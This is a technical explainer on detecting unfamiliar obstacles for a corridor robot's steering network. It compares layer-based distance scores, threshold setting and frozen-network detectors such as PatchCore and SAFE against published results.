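The similarity measure used to score a reconstruction compares brightness, contrast and structure in small patches and equals 1 for a perfect match. The average was about 0.7 for new pictures from the same road dataset and almost 0 for pictures from an indoor track for model cars. The alarm flagged all 500 indoor pictures. It also separated road pictures with added noise from clean ones, though less clearly.

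Chen and colleagues did not test their method on a familiar scene with one obstacle added, and it may be badly suited to that case. If the box's signal disappears in the steering network's deep layers, the step that removes the clouds also removes the box. The mask for the blocked corridor is then almost the same as for the clear one, and the autoencoder rebuilds both equally well. Even if the box did appear in the mask, it might affect only 2% of the patches. If the similarity in those patches fell from 0.7 to 0, the average over all patches would fall only to 0.686.

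### Published measurements by depth

No published study seems to have followed a real, unfamiliar obstacle through the layers of a steering classifier. Two reports on driving networks come close, but both rely on looking at feature maps.

*End to End Learning for Self-Driving Cars* (2016), an earlier report on PilotNet, shows the feature maps from the first two layers for two pictures. The maps show a clear outline of an unpaved road, but mostly noise for a forest. So useful structure can be missing even from shallow layers, although the forest was the whole scene rather than one object in it, and the filters were still active.

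*Robust Behavioral Cloning for Autonomous Vehicles using End-to-End Imitation Learning* (2020) compares the first three layers of networks trained for different tasks. A network trained for simple driving responded mainly to road edges, and one trained to avoid collisions responded strongly to obstacles. But each network received a picture from its own training set. The robot's engineers would also need to see how the simple-driving network responds to the picture with the obstacle.

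*The Tunnel Effect* measured this in ordinary image classifiers, including VGG-19, a 19-layer network trained on CIFAR-10. A probe for the ten training classes reached 95% of the network's final accuracy by layer 7, so the compressing "tunnel" described earlier took up most of the network. The tunnel formed early in training, and the rank of the deep layers' features fell to about the number of classes within the first 75 steps. In simple fully connected networks, compression started at the fourth layer no matter how many layers the researchers added. If the robot's network behaves like this, stopping its training early won't prevent the loss, and extra layers could make it worse.

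*What Variables Affect Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Pretrained Models?* extended the test on unfamiliar categories to 64 networks, using eight datasets for each. It reports the share of the best layer's probe accuracy that the final features retain. For example, if the best layer's probe scores 60% and the final features' probe scores 45%, the network retains 75%. Averaged over the datasets, 39 networks retained less than 80%, while four retained at least 95%.

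Several comparisons from the same study bear on the robot:

| Change | Share retained before | Share retained after |
|---|---|---|
| 11 layers to 17 layers | 89% | 69% |
| No random cropping or flipping to both | 64% | 78% |
| Max pooling in all five stages to pooling in the last three only | 65% | 84% |

As in *The Tunnel Effect*, networks trained on more classes lost less, and so did those trained on larger pictures. Of eight widely used networks pretrained on ImageNet, only the two versions of ResNet-50 showed the effect, and it was weak. The corridor robot sometimes receives pictures shrunk to 64 pixels, which suggests a larger loss.

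These probes classified objects into new categories, which is different from detecting that an object is present. A layer could lose the differences between flower species and still respond to every flower. The objects were also the main subjects of their pictures, as in the PASCAL experiments.

Training may not be the only cause of the falling accuracy. Hermann and Lampinen found a decline in an untrained AlexNet, though they had made its fully connected layers much narrower than usual, which may have contributed. Yang and colleagues measured collapse only in the final features, so their results don't show at which layer it begins.

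*Intermediate Layer Classifiers for OOD Generalization* (Uselis and Oh, 2025) reports the opposite pattern in photographs of faces, with the deepest layer reacting most strongly to groups that were rare in training. The paper used a ratio much like the one in the paired test, but for groups of pictures. It divided the average squared distance between test and training pictures of one group by the average squared distance among those training pictures. The score was the absolute difference between this ratio and 1, and for rare groups it was larger in the final features than in the layers before them. Because the score has no sign, it can't show whether the test pictures moved away from the training pictures or closer to them. A plot of the features for one rare group did show the test and training pictures furthest apart in the last layer.

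Those groups appeared in training, though rarely, and they combined familiar features in unusual ways, such as blond hair on men. The gradient for such features isn't zero, so training can strengthen the response to them. An unusual type of doorway that appears in only a few of the corridor robot's training pictures might behave the same way, with a ratio that rises with depth while the box's ratio falls.

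## Turning the classifier's own layers into an alarm

In the constructed paired test, the box changed the first three layers more than an ordinary repeat drive did, so an alarm could use those layers directly. A moving robot has no clear copy of the scene to subtract. The alarm instead compares each new frame with a statistical model of clear frames, which the engineers can build without retraining the classifier:

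1. Divide the clear recordings into three sets. Keep all the frames from one drive in the same set, because neighbouring frames are nearly identical.
2. Run the first set through the classifier and save the feature maps of several layers.
3. At each layer, fit a model of the normal values.
4. Run the second set through the classifier and score how far each frame lies from the model at each layer. Record the mean and standard deviation of each layer's scores.
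5. Score a new frame in the same way, then subtract each layer's mean and divide by its standard deviation.
6. Combine the layers' scores into one.
7. Compute the combined score for every frame in the third set, and choose a threshold that few of them exceed.

*Prototype Fusion* (Gul, Elmahallawy and colleagues, 2026) describes a simple version. The method averages each feature map over the picture, scales the resulting vector to length 1, and averages these vectors within each class. A layer's score for a new picture is the cosine similarity between the picture's vector and the closest class average, and the scores from all layers count equally. On a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, the method had an average AUROC of 0.950 across five collections of unfamiliar pictures, against 0.927 for the next-best method. On a RegNet trained on ImageNet, a method that needs only the last layers did better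 by 3.5 percentage points.

### Two ways to measure distance

The *Mahalanobis distance* takes into account how features normally vary together. Its square is

D² = (z − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ)

where z is the list of features for the new frame, μ is their mean over clear frames, and Σ is their covariance matrix. For two features that each have a standard deviation of 1, this becomes

D² = (a² − 2rab + b²) / (1 − r²)

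where a and b are the features' deviations from their means and r is the correlation between them.

Suppose r is 0.8, so the two features usually rise and fall together. If both are 1 above their means, D² is (1 − 1.6 + 1) / 0.36 = 1.1. If one is 1 above and the other 1 below, D² is (1 + 1.6 + 1) / 0.36 = 10. The ordinary distance from the mean is 1.41 in both cases, but D² is larger for the second frame because its features move in opposite directions, which is unusual for this pair.

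Anthony and Kamnitsas (2023), in *On the use of Mahalanobis distance for out-of-distribution detection with neural networks*, fit a separate mean and covariance for each class and take the smallest distance. This would also help the corridor robot, since the average of all "left" and "right" frames together may not resemble any real corridor.

The *nearest-neighbour distance* needs no covariance matrix. The engineers store the features of many clear frames and average the distances from the new frame to the K closest ones:

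N = (1/K) × Σ ‖z − zᵢ‖

Suppose K is 2 and the stored frames lie at (−1, −1), (0, 0), (0.8, 1) and (1, 1.2), measured from the mean. A new frame at (1, 1) is 0.2 from each of its two nearest neighbours, so N is 0.2. A new frame at (1, −1) is 1.41 and 2.0 from its two nearest neighbours, so N is 1.7.

This distance works better for rare but normal scenes, such as a lift lobby, as long as a few such frames are stored, but it needs much more memory. If layer 3 of the robot's network has 48 filters and maps of 22×22 cells, storing that layer for 5,000 frames takes about 465 MB. If training has collapsed the final features, both distances can still fail on them, which is one reason to include earlier layers.

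### Keeping a score for every position

Gul and colleagues average each map over the whole picture before measuring distance, as do Anthony and Kamnitsas. This dilutes the effect of a small object, just as average pooling does inside the classifier, because a box 24 pixels wide affects only about 42 of the 484 cells in layer 3.

The engineers can instead compute a distance at each cell, using that cell's mean and covariance, and use the largest distance as the layer's score. This also keeps the calculation manageable. The covariance matrix for 48 filters at one cell has 1,176 distinct entries, while a single matrix for all 23,232 values in the layer would have about 270 million.

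Using a separate model for each cell also captures where things normally appear. Vertical edges are common at the sides of a corridor picture, because of the door frames, but rare in the middle of the floor. With one model shared by all cells, the side of a box on the floor would seem as normal as a door frame. But doorways cross the middle of the picture when the robot turns, so the recordings have to include plenty of turns. If the camera sways, the engineers can include the surrounding cells in each cell's model.

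*Don't Miss Out on Novelty* (Sivaprasad and Fritz, 2023) provides some evidence for local scores. It compares several detectors on MVTec, a collection of product photographs in which the anomalies are defects. PatchCore, which compares small patches, had an AUROC of 0.991, while a detector that compares the features of whole pictures had 0.864. On photographs of a new but similar category, such as wolves instead of dogs, PatchCore did worse than the other detector, with 0.672 against 0.894. The MVTec result is more relevant here because a box on a corridor floor is more like a defect than like a new category. But PatchCore takes its features from a network pretrained on ImageNet, so the result doesn't show that the robot's own layers would work as well.

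Taking the highest of 484 scores makes false alarms more likely. If each cell exceeded its own threshold in 1% of clear frames, independently of the others, 99% of clear frames would contain at least one such cell. Neighbouring cells share much of their receptive fields, so the real figure would be lower, but could still be far too high. The threshold should therefore be set from the highest score in each clear frame rather than from individual cell scores.

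### Combining the layers

Raw distances from different layers are not comparable. Suppose clear frames score 40 on average in layer 1, with a standard deviation of 8, and 12 in layer 3, with a standard deviation of 2. A new frame scores 56 in layer 1 and 20 in layer 3. The increase is larger in layer 1, but step 5 converts the scores to 2 and 4 standard deviations above average, so the frame is more unusual in layer 3.

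Anthony and Kamnitsas standardise the scores this way, using the mean and standard deviation from the training pictures. A separate set of clear frames is safer. Training pictures tend to lie closer to the model fitted to them than new frames do, so their scores understate normal variation.

The engineers can then add the standardised scores or take the highest. If five layers vary independently, the sum has a standard deviation of √5 = 2.24 on clear frames. The two rules favour different anomalies:

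| Scores in the five layers | Sum, in standard deviations | Highest score |
|---|---|---|
| 5, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 2.2 | 5 |
| 2, 2, 2, 2, 2 | 4.5 | 2 |

Adding the layers' scores works better when an object produces a weak response in many layers, while taking the highest score works better when only one layer responds. The corridor robot's box is somewhere between these cases because it produces a strong response in the first layers and almost none in the last.

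Choosing layer weights based on known anomalies is risky. Anthony and Kamnitsas trained a ResNet18 to tell two conditions apart on chest X-rays, then pasted either grey squares or white rings into new scans. The weights that worked best for one shape worsened detection of the other.

They therefore also tried four separate alarms at different depths, each with its own threshold, and flagged a scan if any of the four went off. They tested these on a network trained only on scans of men without medical devices, using scans with pacemakers and scans of women as the anomalies. Balanced accuracy, the average of the share of anomalies caught and the share of normal scans accepted, was 71.4%, compared with 68.1% for the best weighted combination. They chose the thresholds using those same anomalies, so they present 71.4% as an upper limit. Using several alarms can also increase the number of false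 alarms, since four alarms that each flag 1% of normal scans can together flag up to 4%.

### Choosing the threshold

If 1% of clear frames exceed the threshold, a camera that takes 30 frames a second triggers 18 false alarms a minute. A robot that stopped for each one would hardly move. For the rate to fall to one false alarm an hour, only one clear frame in 108,000 can exceed the threshold.

An hour of clear recordings isn't enough to confirm such a low rate. If false alarms occur independently and the engineers see none in T hours, the 95% upper bound on the rate is about 3/T per hour. They would need three hours without a false alarm to show that the rate is at most one an hour, and 30 hours to show at most one in ten hours.

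Requiring several high scores in a row reduces false alarms, but by less than a simple calculation suggests. If frames were independent, three in a row would all exceed a 1% threshold about once in a million frames, or once every nine hours at 30 frames per second. In practice, a reflection that lasts two seconds can raise the score in 60 consecutive frames. The engineers should count separate episodes of high scores in their recordings instead of multiplying probabilities.

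Waiting also uses up stopping distance. Ten frames take a third of a second, and at half a metre a second the robot travels 17 cm in that time. The test for misses should include this delay.

The threshold is only valid for conditions like those in the clear recordings. If those recordings were all made on cloudy days, the false-alarm rate on a sunny afternoon could be much higher.

### Which layers to use

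Anthony and Kamnitsas come closest to testing a new object in a familiar scene. They trained networks to recognise pleural effusion (fluid around the lungs) on chest X-rays that showed no medical devices, then used X-rays with pacemakers as anomalies. The table gives the AUROC for two networks.

| Alarm | ResNet18 | VGG16 |
|---|---|---|
| Highest softmax probability | 0.584 | 0.583 |
| Mahalanobis distance, last hidden layer | 0.571 | 0.558 |
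| Mahalanobis distance, sum of all layers | 0.645 | 0.660 |
| Same sum without the last hidden layer | 0.714 | 0.674 |
| Mahalanobis distance, best single layer | 0.751 | 0.764 |

The final features did little better than guessing, and leaving them out improved the sum. The best single layer did even better, but the researchers could identify it only by testing every layer on the pacemakers. The best layer also depended on the anomaly. Pasted grey squares were easiest to detect in the earlier layers of a ResNet18, while pacemakers were easiest to detect in a deep layer near the end.

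Even an AUROC of 0.75 is too low for a useful alarm. Averaging over whole maps may have lowered the score, since a pacemaker covers a small part of a scan. The score may not be due entirely to the pacemaker, because patients who have one probably differ from others in age and heart condition.

Two studies from 2025 compared layers on ordinary photographs and seem to disagree. In February, Guglielmo and Masana (2025), in *Leveraging Intermediate Representations for Better Out-of-Distribution Detection*, reported hidden layers that beat the output. They used the *energy* score, which in its simplest form is

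E = −ln Σ exp(aᵢ)

where the aᵢ are normally the logits. For the clear corridor with logits of 6.0, 1.0 and 0.5, E is −ln 407.8 = −6.0. A higher energy is supposed to indicate an anomaly. Guglielmo and Masana applied the same formula to the activations of every hidden layer.

With a ResNet18 trained on CIFAR-10, the energy of the logits had an AUROC of 0.876 on new categories of similar photographs and 0.912 on very different pictures, such as house numbers and textures. The best hidden layer had 0.903 and 0.960, but Guglielmo and Masana picked that layer with an *oracle*, a procedure that uses labels showing which test pictures are anomalies.

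Some of the best layers also ranked the pictures in reverse, with lower energy for anomalies. A layer that does this 80% of the time has an AUROC of 0.20, which becomes 0.80 if the alarm flags low scores instead. The published results use whichever direction works. Engineers with only clear recordings can't know which layer or direction to use, so these figures show what information the layers contain, not how well a real alarm would perform.

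Even when the oracle chose the best hidden layer, the output did better in 8 of 24 comparisons across several networks and datasets. Alarms that combined all the layers without an oracle did not beat the output on average. The version based on Mahalanobis distance beat the output on handwritten digits, house numbers and textures, but its AUROC fell to 0.665 on similar photographs.

In October, Meza De la Jara, Rodriguez-Opazo and colleagues (2025), in *Mysteries of the Deep*, found that most networks detected anomalies best at or near the final layer. Using any other single layer brought small and inconsistent gains at best. The two studies differed in almost every part of their design:

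| | Guglielmo and Masana | Meza De la Jara and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Networks | mainly ResNets, plus one other convolutional network and one transformer | seven families, mostly transformers |
| Training | labelled photographs from CIFAR or ImageNet | mostly large-scale pretraining, some of it with captions |
| Anomalies | new categories, digits, textures, damaged pictures | plants and animals, scenes, textures |
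| Score | energy of a layer's own activations | confidence after applying the network's final step to the layer |
| Reported layer | best one, chosen by an oracle | every layer tested |

The choice of score probably explains part of the difference. The network's final step learned to use the last layer's features, so applying it to an earlier layer puts that layer at a disadvantage, while energy doesn't depend on that step.

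Where the studies overlap, they largely agree. Guglielmo and Masana also found that the best layers for new categories tended to be late ones, and the output of their transformer beat its best hidden layer in four of eight comparisons. The studies would conflict only if they reported different results for the same network, score and anomalies, and neither includes that comparison.

Meza De la Jara and colleagues had more success combining layers, always including the final one. Combining three to six layers clearly helped several versions of CLIP, a model trained to match pictures with captions, but made little difference to transformers trained on labelled pictures. The corridor robot's network also learned from labels, so it may not improve as CLIP did. The best combinations also depended on which pictures counted as normal. Only four combinations were among the 50 best for both ImageNet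 and PASCAL.

Neither study tested a small obstacle in a familiar scene. Their anomalies were different photographs or damage to the whole picture, and both studies gave each picture a single score. Energy would also be a poor choice for detecting a small box. The exponential makes the strongest activations dominate the sum, so the box would noticeably change the score only if it produced some of the strongest activations in the picture.

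The damaged pictures point to a practical problem with hidden layers. For a change in brightness, the AUROC was 0.565 at the output and 0.830 in the best hidden layer. That would be useful for detecting lighting changes, but on the robot such a layer could set off an alarm whenever the sun came out.

More recent work also gives no general rule. *Catalyst* (2026) found that activation statistics from the last stage of an ImageNet ResNet-50 separated familiar from unfamiliar pictures, but those from the first three stages hardly did. The paper's explanation is that all natural photographs contain similar edges and textures. This matters less for a corridor robot with a separate model at each position, because an edge can be ordinary near the wall and unusual on the floor.

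In *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026), adding intermediate layers improved a nearest-neighbour score but not a variant of the Mahalanobis distance, and the best layer varied between datasets. *Layer Selection in VLMs for Zero-Shot OOD Detection via Multi-Resolution Entropy Estimation* (2026) found that the useful depth in a medical image model depended on the type of scan.

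The robot's engineers should therefore choose layers by testing their own network. They can run the paired test on some groups of objects, keep the layers that respond clearly, and test the alarm on the groups they held back. If they have no obstacle pictures, they can reasonably start by weighting a few layers from different depths equally, since any other choice would be a guess about the anomaly.

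### Measuring what the network leaves unexplained

Distance scores can miss an object if the layer has no features that respond to it. Sivaprasad and Fritz tried to detect such objects by measuring how much of the input plays no part in the network's computation.

The method needs a type of network called B-cos. An ordinary filter's output is the length of its input times the length of its weights times the cosine of the angle between them. A B-cos network raises the absolute value of the cosine to a power B, which was 1.5 in most of the experiments. A cosine of 0.5 then counts as 0.35, so training favours weights that closely match the inputs they respond to.

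For any single picture, the whole network is equivalent to one set of weights, with one weight for each input value. This set is the picture's *explanation*, and the novelty score is

novelty = 1 − cos(angle between the input and its explanation)

In a picture with only three values, a clear corridor might be (2, 2, 0) and its explanation (1, 1, 0). Both point in the same direction, so the novelty is 0. A large box changes the picture to (2, 2, 1), but the network ignores the third value, so the explanation stays the same. The cosine falls to 4 / (3 × 1.414) = 0.943, and the novelty rises to 0.057. A small box that adds only 0.3 raises the novelty to just 0.006. A score for the whole picture therefore dilutes the effect of small objects here too.

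The full anomaly score adds the weighted novelty to a familiarity score, which is the sum of the distances to the two nearest normal pictures. In one test, the combination raised accuracy from 0.78 to 0.91 for dogs against wolves, but left it at 0.95 for aeroplanes against rockets. On MVTec, the combined AUROC was 0.893, well below PatchCore's 0.991.

Sivaprasad and Fritz also report about 40% fewer errors after adding novelty. They call these errors false positives in some places and false negatives in others, so it is unclear whether the method reduced false alarms or misses. An oracle also chose the threshold for each class, so the reduction might be smaller in practice.

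The robot's engineers would have to replace their classifier with a B-cos network to use this method. They would also need to check how much of a clear corridor goes unexplained. A classifier that chooses between "left", "straight" and "right" may ignore posters and floor stains as well as boxes, and all of these would add to the novelty score.

### Scoring only the objects a detector finds

Scoring each object separately, as Dietterich and Guyer suggested, also avoids dilution. *SAFE* (Wilson, Fischer and colleagues, 2022) adds an alarm to an existing object detector, a network that draws boxes around objects and labels them. For each box, SAFE cuts out the matching region from the feature maps of four layers and joins the results into one list. A small additional network turns the list into an anomaly score.

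Wilson and colleagues trained that small network without any unfamiliar objects. They slightly changed the pixels of familiar pictures in the direction that most increased the detector's loss, and trained the network to tell the changed objects from the originals.

The four chosen layers combine a *residual connection* with *batch normalisation*. The residual connection adds a layer's input to its output, which helps preserve differences between pictures. Batch normalisation rescales activations using averages from training, and unfamiliar inputs can produce unusually high values after this step. For a ResNet-50 detector trained on PASCAL and tested on unfamiliar objects from OpenImages, FPR@95 was 20% with these four layers and 27% with all 60 convolutional layers, so adding layers can make an alarm worse. Random sets of 16 other layers averaged 66%.

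A rival method that requires retraining the detector had an FPR@95 of 51% on the same test. On unfamiliar objects from another collection, MS-COCO, the two methods were almost equal at 47% and 48%, but SAFE had a lower AUROC (0.80 against 0.89).

SAFE can only flag objects that the detector has put in a box, and these results don't count unboxed objects as misses. In the street pictures of Mütze and colleagues, Faster R-CNN, the type of detector used with SAFE, missed 79% of the real unusual objects. If SAFE flagged 80% of the remaining 21%, the whole system would catch about 17%. The 79% and 80% figures come from different pictures and different trained detectors, so this calculation only illustrates how the losses multiply. An alarm that scores every cell doesn't depend on an object detector.

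## Checking the scene with a second network

An alarm on the classifier's own layers works only if one of those layers responds to an obstacle differently than it does to ordinary clutter. In the constructed paired test, layer 1 had the highest ratio for the box, but a shadow with equally sharp edges would activate the same edge filters just as strongly. A threshold low enough to catch the box would then also stop the robot for shadows. Deeper layers could combine more evidence to tell the box from the shadow, but training on clear corridors doesn't reward that. Some engineers can't read the layers' activations at all, because they bought the classifier as a sealed unit that outputs only three probabilities.

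In either case, they can add a second network that isn't used for steering and only checks whether the scene looks like the clear recordings. This can be a *frozen pretrained network*, which was trained earlier on broad image data and isn't trained further. They compare its features for the current scene with its features for clear scenes. Or they can use a network that redraws the scene without the obstacle, and compare the drawing with the camera picture.

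### Frozen features on a farm field

A network trained on ImageNet has learned to distinguish 1,000 categories, so it has features for many materials and shapes that never appear in the robot's corridors. It keeps those features as long as nobody retrains it on clear corridors.

Christiansen, Nielsen and colleagues (2016), in *DeepAnomaly*, used such a network on a tractor mowing a grass field in Denmark. Their detector works like this:

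1. Take a version of AlexNet trained on ImageNet and remove its last pooling layer and its fully connected layers. The output is now a grid of cells with 256 features each.
2. Run 56 background pictures through it, all from one crossing of the field.
3. Pool the cells from every position and picture, and compute the mean and variance of each feature.
4. Score each cell of a new picture by its distance from the mean, after dividing each feature's deviation by its standard deviation.
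5. Flag the cells that score above a threshold.

The test set had 48 pictures from 12 scenes, with people, mannequins, barrels, wells and houses. To judge the results, Christiansen and colleagues used the F1 score:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

where precision is the share of flagged items that really are obstacles, and recall is the share of obstacles flagged. A precision of 0.9 and a recall of 0.6 give an F1 of 0.72.

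That is the detector's score for finding people. Faster R-CNN scored 0.56 on the same task, and YOLO, another object detector, scored 0.39. The detector's advantage over Faster R-CNN came from people 45 to 90 metres away, and the two did about equally well within 30 metres. The detector took 25 milliseconds per picture, or 4 if another detector had already computed the features.

These scores are probably too favourable. Christiansen and colleagues tried 460 combinations of network, layer and statistical model, and used the test pictures to choose both the combination and the threshold. The rival detectors also got their best thresholds, but nobody had chosen those detectors from hundreds of versions for their performance on this field. The background pictures also came from the same field as the test pictures. Christiansen and colleagues argue that this is acceptable because such a detector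 is supposed to learn one particular place, which is also true of the corridor robot.

One of their findings seems to contradict the earlier advice to model each cell separately. On the field, a single model for the whole picture, or one for each row, did better than one for each cell. This may be because a model for one cell has only 56 examples, one per picture, which is too few to estimate the covariance of 256 features. Pooling all the cells in the 13×13 grid gives 9,464 examples. Pooling also loses little on the field because grass looks much the same everywhere in the picture, whereas in a corridor it would mix door frames with floor.

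### A factory vehicle trained on one run

In *Anomaly detection as vision-based obstacle detection for vehicle automation in industrial environment* (2022), Wenning, Adlon and Burggräf tried the approach indoors. They wanted new cars to drive themselves around the factory at 1 metre per second, using only the camera behind the windscreen. For the experiment, they mounted a camera on a small transport vehicle. They fitted the normal model to 89 pictures from a single drive without obstacles, then tested it on 627 pictures from roughly the same places, 298 of them with anomalies.

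The table compares three versions. The fourth column gives the share of normal pixels that each version flags when its threshold is set to catch 99.99% of obstacle pixels.

| Frozen network | Normal model | F1 per pixel | Normal pixels flagged | Pictures per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50V2 | balanced Gaussian | 0.84 | 11% | 2.7 |
| ResNet50V2 | ordinary Gaussian | 0.75 | 13% | 2.7 |
| MobileNetV2 | ordinary Gaussian | 0.70 | 16% | 21.7 |

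Most patches of a factory picture show bare floor, so the balanced model adds a patch only if it lies far enough from the model built so far. This cut 20,025 patches to 2,314. Suppose a feature is 0 for floor and 10 for a barrier beside the path, and that 95 of every 100 patches show floor. The mean is 0.5 and the standard deviation 2.2, so a normal barrier is 4.4 standard deviations from the mean and sets off the alarm. With equal numbers of floor and barrier patches, the mean and standard deviation are both 5, and the barrier is only 1 standard deviation from the mean. The drawback is that an unfamiliar object with a value of 7 also moves closer to the mean, from 3.0 standard deviations to 0.4, which makes it harder to detect.

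Wenning and colleagues also asked whether the vehicle would stop. They labelled a frame "stop" if an obstacle lay inside a half-circle covering the lower part of the picture. The fast MobileNetV2 version correctly classified all 107 frames with an obstacle in the half-circle and all 317 frames with no anomaly.

But this perfect score excludes the other 203 frames, most of which showed an obstacle outside the half-circle. The detector flagged only some of these, which Wenning and colleagues consider acceptable because the vehicle can keep driving until the obstacle is close. The score also depends on a threshold chosen from the test results. Successive frames are not independent, but even if the 107 obstacle frames were, catching all of them would only show that the miss rate is below 2.8%. The paper's safety requirement is less than one failure in a million hours.

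A yellow floor marking got the lowest score of any obstacle. Markings, barriers and chains had stood beside the path during the training drive, and the researchers put them on the path for the test. The normal model pooled all positions, so it could not treat a barrier in front of the vehicle differently from one at the side. Wenning and colleagues suggest including position in future versions. For the corridor robot, a reasonable compromise would be to pool each cell with its near neighbours, which gives each model more examples without mixing the middle of the floor with the walls.

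The highest scores on clear frames had a different cause. The vehicle had taken a slightly different route from the training drive, so a familiar barrier or tool trolley appeared at an unfamiliar angle. Training on a few more clear drives would probably lower these scores.

### Comparing patches with a memory

A single Gaussian fits poorly when normal patches form separate groups, as floor and barriers do. PatchCore instead divides the frozen network's feature maps into small patches, stores a selection of those from clear pictures, and scores each new patch by its distance to the nearest stored one. In the example above, the stored values would be 0 and 10, so the barrier would score 0 and the unfamiliar object, with a value of 7, would score 3.

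The selection, called a *coreset*, keeps the memory small. The usual procedure adds one patch at a time, each time choosing the one farthest from those already selected. It keeps only a few of the thousands of nearly identical floor patches, but still keeps the only patch of a fire extinguisher. Keeping one patch in a hundred would reduce the 465 MB of stored features in the earlier example to less than 5 MB.

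For the same reason, if somebody dropped a glove during one of the "clear" recordings, the procedure would keep patches showing the glove, and the alarm would then not go off for gloves. The most unusual patches enter the memory first, so the engineers can catch most such mistakes by looking through the first few hundred.

PatchCore normally ignores position, so a stored door frame can make the side of a box look normal. PaDiM, a related method, fits a separate Gaussian at each position. It suits products photographed from a fixed angle, but a robot that turns and sways would need many more clear pictures to use it.

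### Choosing layers of the frozen network

Even with a frozen network, you still have to choose which layers to use. *Exploring the Importance of Pretrained Feature Extractors for Unsupervised Anomaly Detection* (Heckler, König and Bergmann, 2023) tested PatchCore and two other methods on MVTec's product photographs, using 16 layers, four from each of four networks. PatchCore's average AUROC differed by about 0.10 between the best and worst layers, and its score for locating defects varied even more. Deeper layers tended to be better for detecting whether a picture contained a defect, and earlier layers for locating it, but the best layer varied by product.

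PatchCore achieved an AUROC of 0.994 using only one layer per product, when an oracle chose the best layer for each. The standard version, which combines layers from several networks, achieved 0.993. Using a single layer would save a lot of computing, but choosing it with the oracle requires pictures of defects.

Heckler and colleagues did find a possible guide to choosing the layer. When they enlarged the input pictures, the best layer could shift to a deeper one, while layers whose features covered a similar share of the picture kept performing similarly. They suggest, but did not test, that the best layer depends on the size of the defect. If so, no single layer would suit a box at every distance, because the box gets larger in the picture as the robot approaches.

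Barusco, Borsatti and colleagues (2024) report results in *PaSTe* that fit that idea. They grouped the layers of several small networks by depth and tested four methods, including PatchCore, on MVTec. The choice of group made little difference to average performance across all products. But for screws, whose defects are about 50 times smaller than those of metal nuts, shallow groups beat middle and deep ones. A group that mixed all depths was usually better still.

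On the grass field, by contrast, accuracy fell in the earlier layers. Christiansen and colleagues tested layers one at a time, looked for people and barrels instead of scratches, and used much older networks. Any of these could explain the difference. As with the classifier's own layers, the robot's engineers can use the paired test to check which result holds in their corridors.

Barusco and colleagues focused mainly on small devices, so their results are relevant to a robot with limited hardware. Replacing PatchCore's usual network with MobileNetV2 cut its memory from 300 MB to 31 MB, while pixel-level F1 fell from 0.57 to 0.53. Their own method, PaSTe, also scored 0.53 and needs only 5 MB. It trains a *student* network to imitate a frozen *teacher* on normal images, then flags places where the two differ. The student shares the teacher's first layers to save computation.

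Both studies used product photographs, and methods may have changed since. Improvements would be hard to detect on MVTec, because an AUROC of 0.993 leaves almost no room for them. The basic approach was still in use in December 2025, when *Domain Feature Collapse* applied nearest-neighbour distances to the frozen features of DINOv2.

### Rebuilding the scene

The autoencoders described earlier reconstruct the camera image, and a large reconstruction error suggests that the image is novel. Richter and Roy ran one alongside the network that steered their robot. In familiar kinds of environment, the robot drove 50% faster than under a cautious baseline policy. In new ones, it drove cautiously, which let it safely collect more training data. But a new kind of environment is easier to detect than one box in a familiar corridor, because the whole image changes.

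An autoencoder can miss the box if its error is averaged over the whole frame. Suppose a clear 64×64-pixel frame has an average error of 5 brightness levels. A 6×6-pixel box covers 36 of the 4,096 pixels. If the autoencoder draws floor of brightness 120 where the box has 180, the error there is 60, but the average rises only from 5.0 to about 5.5. The average error could easily vary that much between clear frames. Using the largest local error instead would make this box obvious.

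That doesn't help if the box is nearly the same colour as the floor. If the box has a brightness of 124, the error there is 4, slightly less than elsewhere in the frame. Comparing features instead of brightness may still reveal a difference in texture, such as cardboard against linoleum. But neither comparison will reveal the box if the autoencoder rebuilds it accurately, which it may do because it has learned to copy edges and flat surfaces in general. These examples are made up, but the poor result for screws in the autoencoder tests by Mantegazza and colleagues is what one would expect when an object is nearly the same colour as its background.

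A depth sensor could detect a box the colour of the floor because the box rises above the floor. But it could miss a well cover or a child lying in tall crops, which may not rise above their surroundings. Christiansen and colleagues give this as a reason for using cameras on farms.

Davy, Ehret and colleagues (2018), in *Reducing Anomaly Detection in Images to Detection in Noise*, rebuild each patch of a picture from the 16 most similar patches elsewhere in it, then look for structure in the difference between the original and the rebuilt version. This needs no clear recordings, but it treats anything that repeats as normal, so it could miss two identical boxes and raise a false alarm over a single poster. In theory, the method's default threshold allows 0.01 false detections per picture, which is still far too many for a moving robot.

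### Erasing pieces of the floor

*Detecting Road Obstacles by Erasing Them* rebuilds only the road. An *inpainting* network, which fills gaps in a picture from their surroundings, redraws the road one square at a time:

1. Find the road in the picture.
2. Cut out a square of 200×200 pixels and fill in its road area, using the surrounding 400×400 pixels as context.
3. Move the square by 60 pixels and repeat until the squares cover the road.
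4. Average the overlapping results, giving more weight to squares centred near the pixel.
5. Pass the original and the redrawn picture to a second network, which marks the differences that suggest an obstacle.

The squares overlap because the inpainting network can redraw an obstacle that is only partly inside the gap. With steps of 60 pixels, at least one square fully covers any obstacle up to 140 pixels wide and high. A larger obstacle may stick out of every square, and one wider than 200 pixels always will. A box takes up more of the image as the robot approaches, so it becomes harder to erase. The paper proposes adapting the size of the squares to perspective.

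The researchers trained the comparison network by pasting people, vehicles and road signs onto roads. They then tested it on real objects that were not in its training pictures. They also trained versions with parts changed or removed to see which parts mattered. The table gives average precision on new road scenes in daylight.

| Version | Average precision |
|---|---|
| Full system | 84.7 |
| Original picture in place of the redrawn one | 81.9 |
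| Whole scene redrawn from predicted labels | 69.9 |
| Redrawn picture, but only pixel differences | 15.3 |

The comparison network lost only 2.8 points when it worked without the redrawn picture. But the system barely worked without the comparison network, because road markings and rough asphalt also differ from their redrawn versions. Most of the performance therefore seems to come from a network trained on pasted obstacles, and the redrawn picture helps it a little. That makes the system a less clear example of learning from normal scenes alone and brings back the risk that the network learns the traces of pasting. The good results on real obstacles suggest that this risk is manageable.

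The system also depends on finding the road. The researchers tested it on a private set of real obstacles on streets and in car parks, with the threshold set to catch 95% of obstacle pixels. When they supplied the true outline of the road, 1.0% of road pixels set off a false alarm. With an outline from a segmentation network, the false alarm rate was 99.1%, because that network had left some obstacles outside the road, where the system didn't look for them. The paper argues that missing these obstacles is safe, since a car won't plan a path through an area it doesn't recognise as road. That argument fails for the corridor robot, because its classifier plans no path and can output "straight" whether or not another network has marked the floor ahead as free.

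### Filtering by domain

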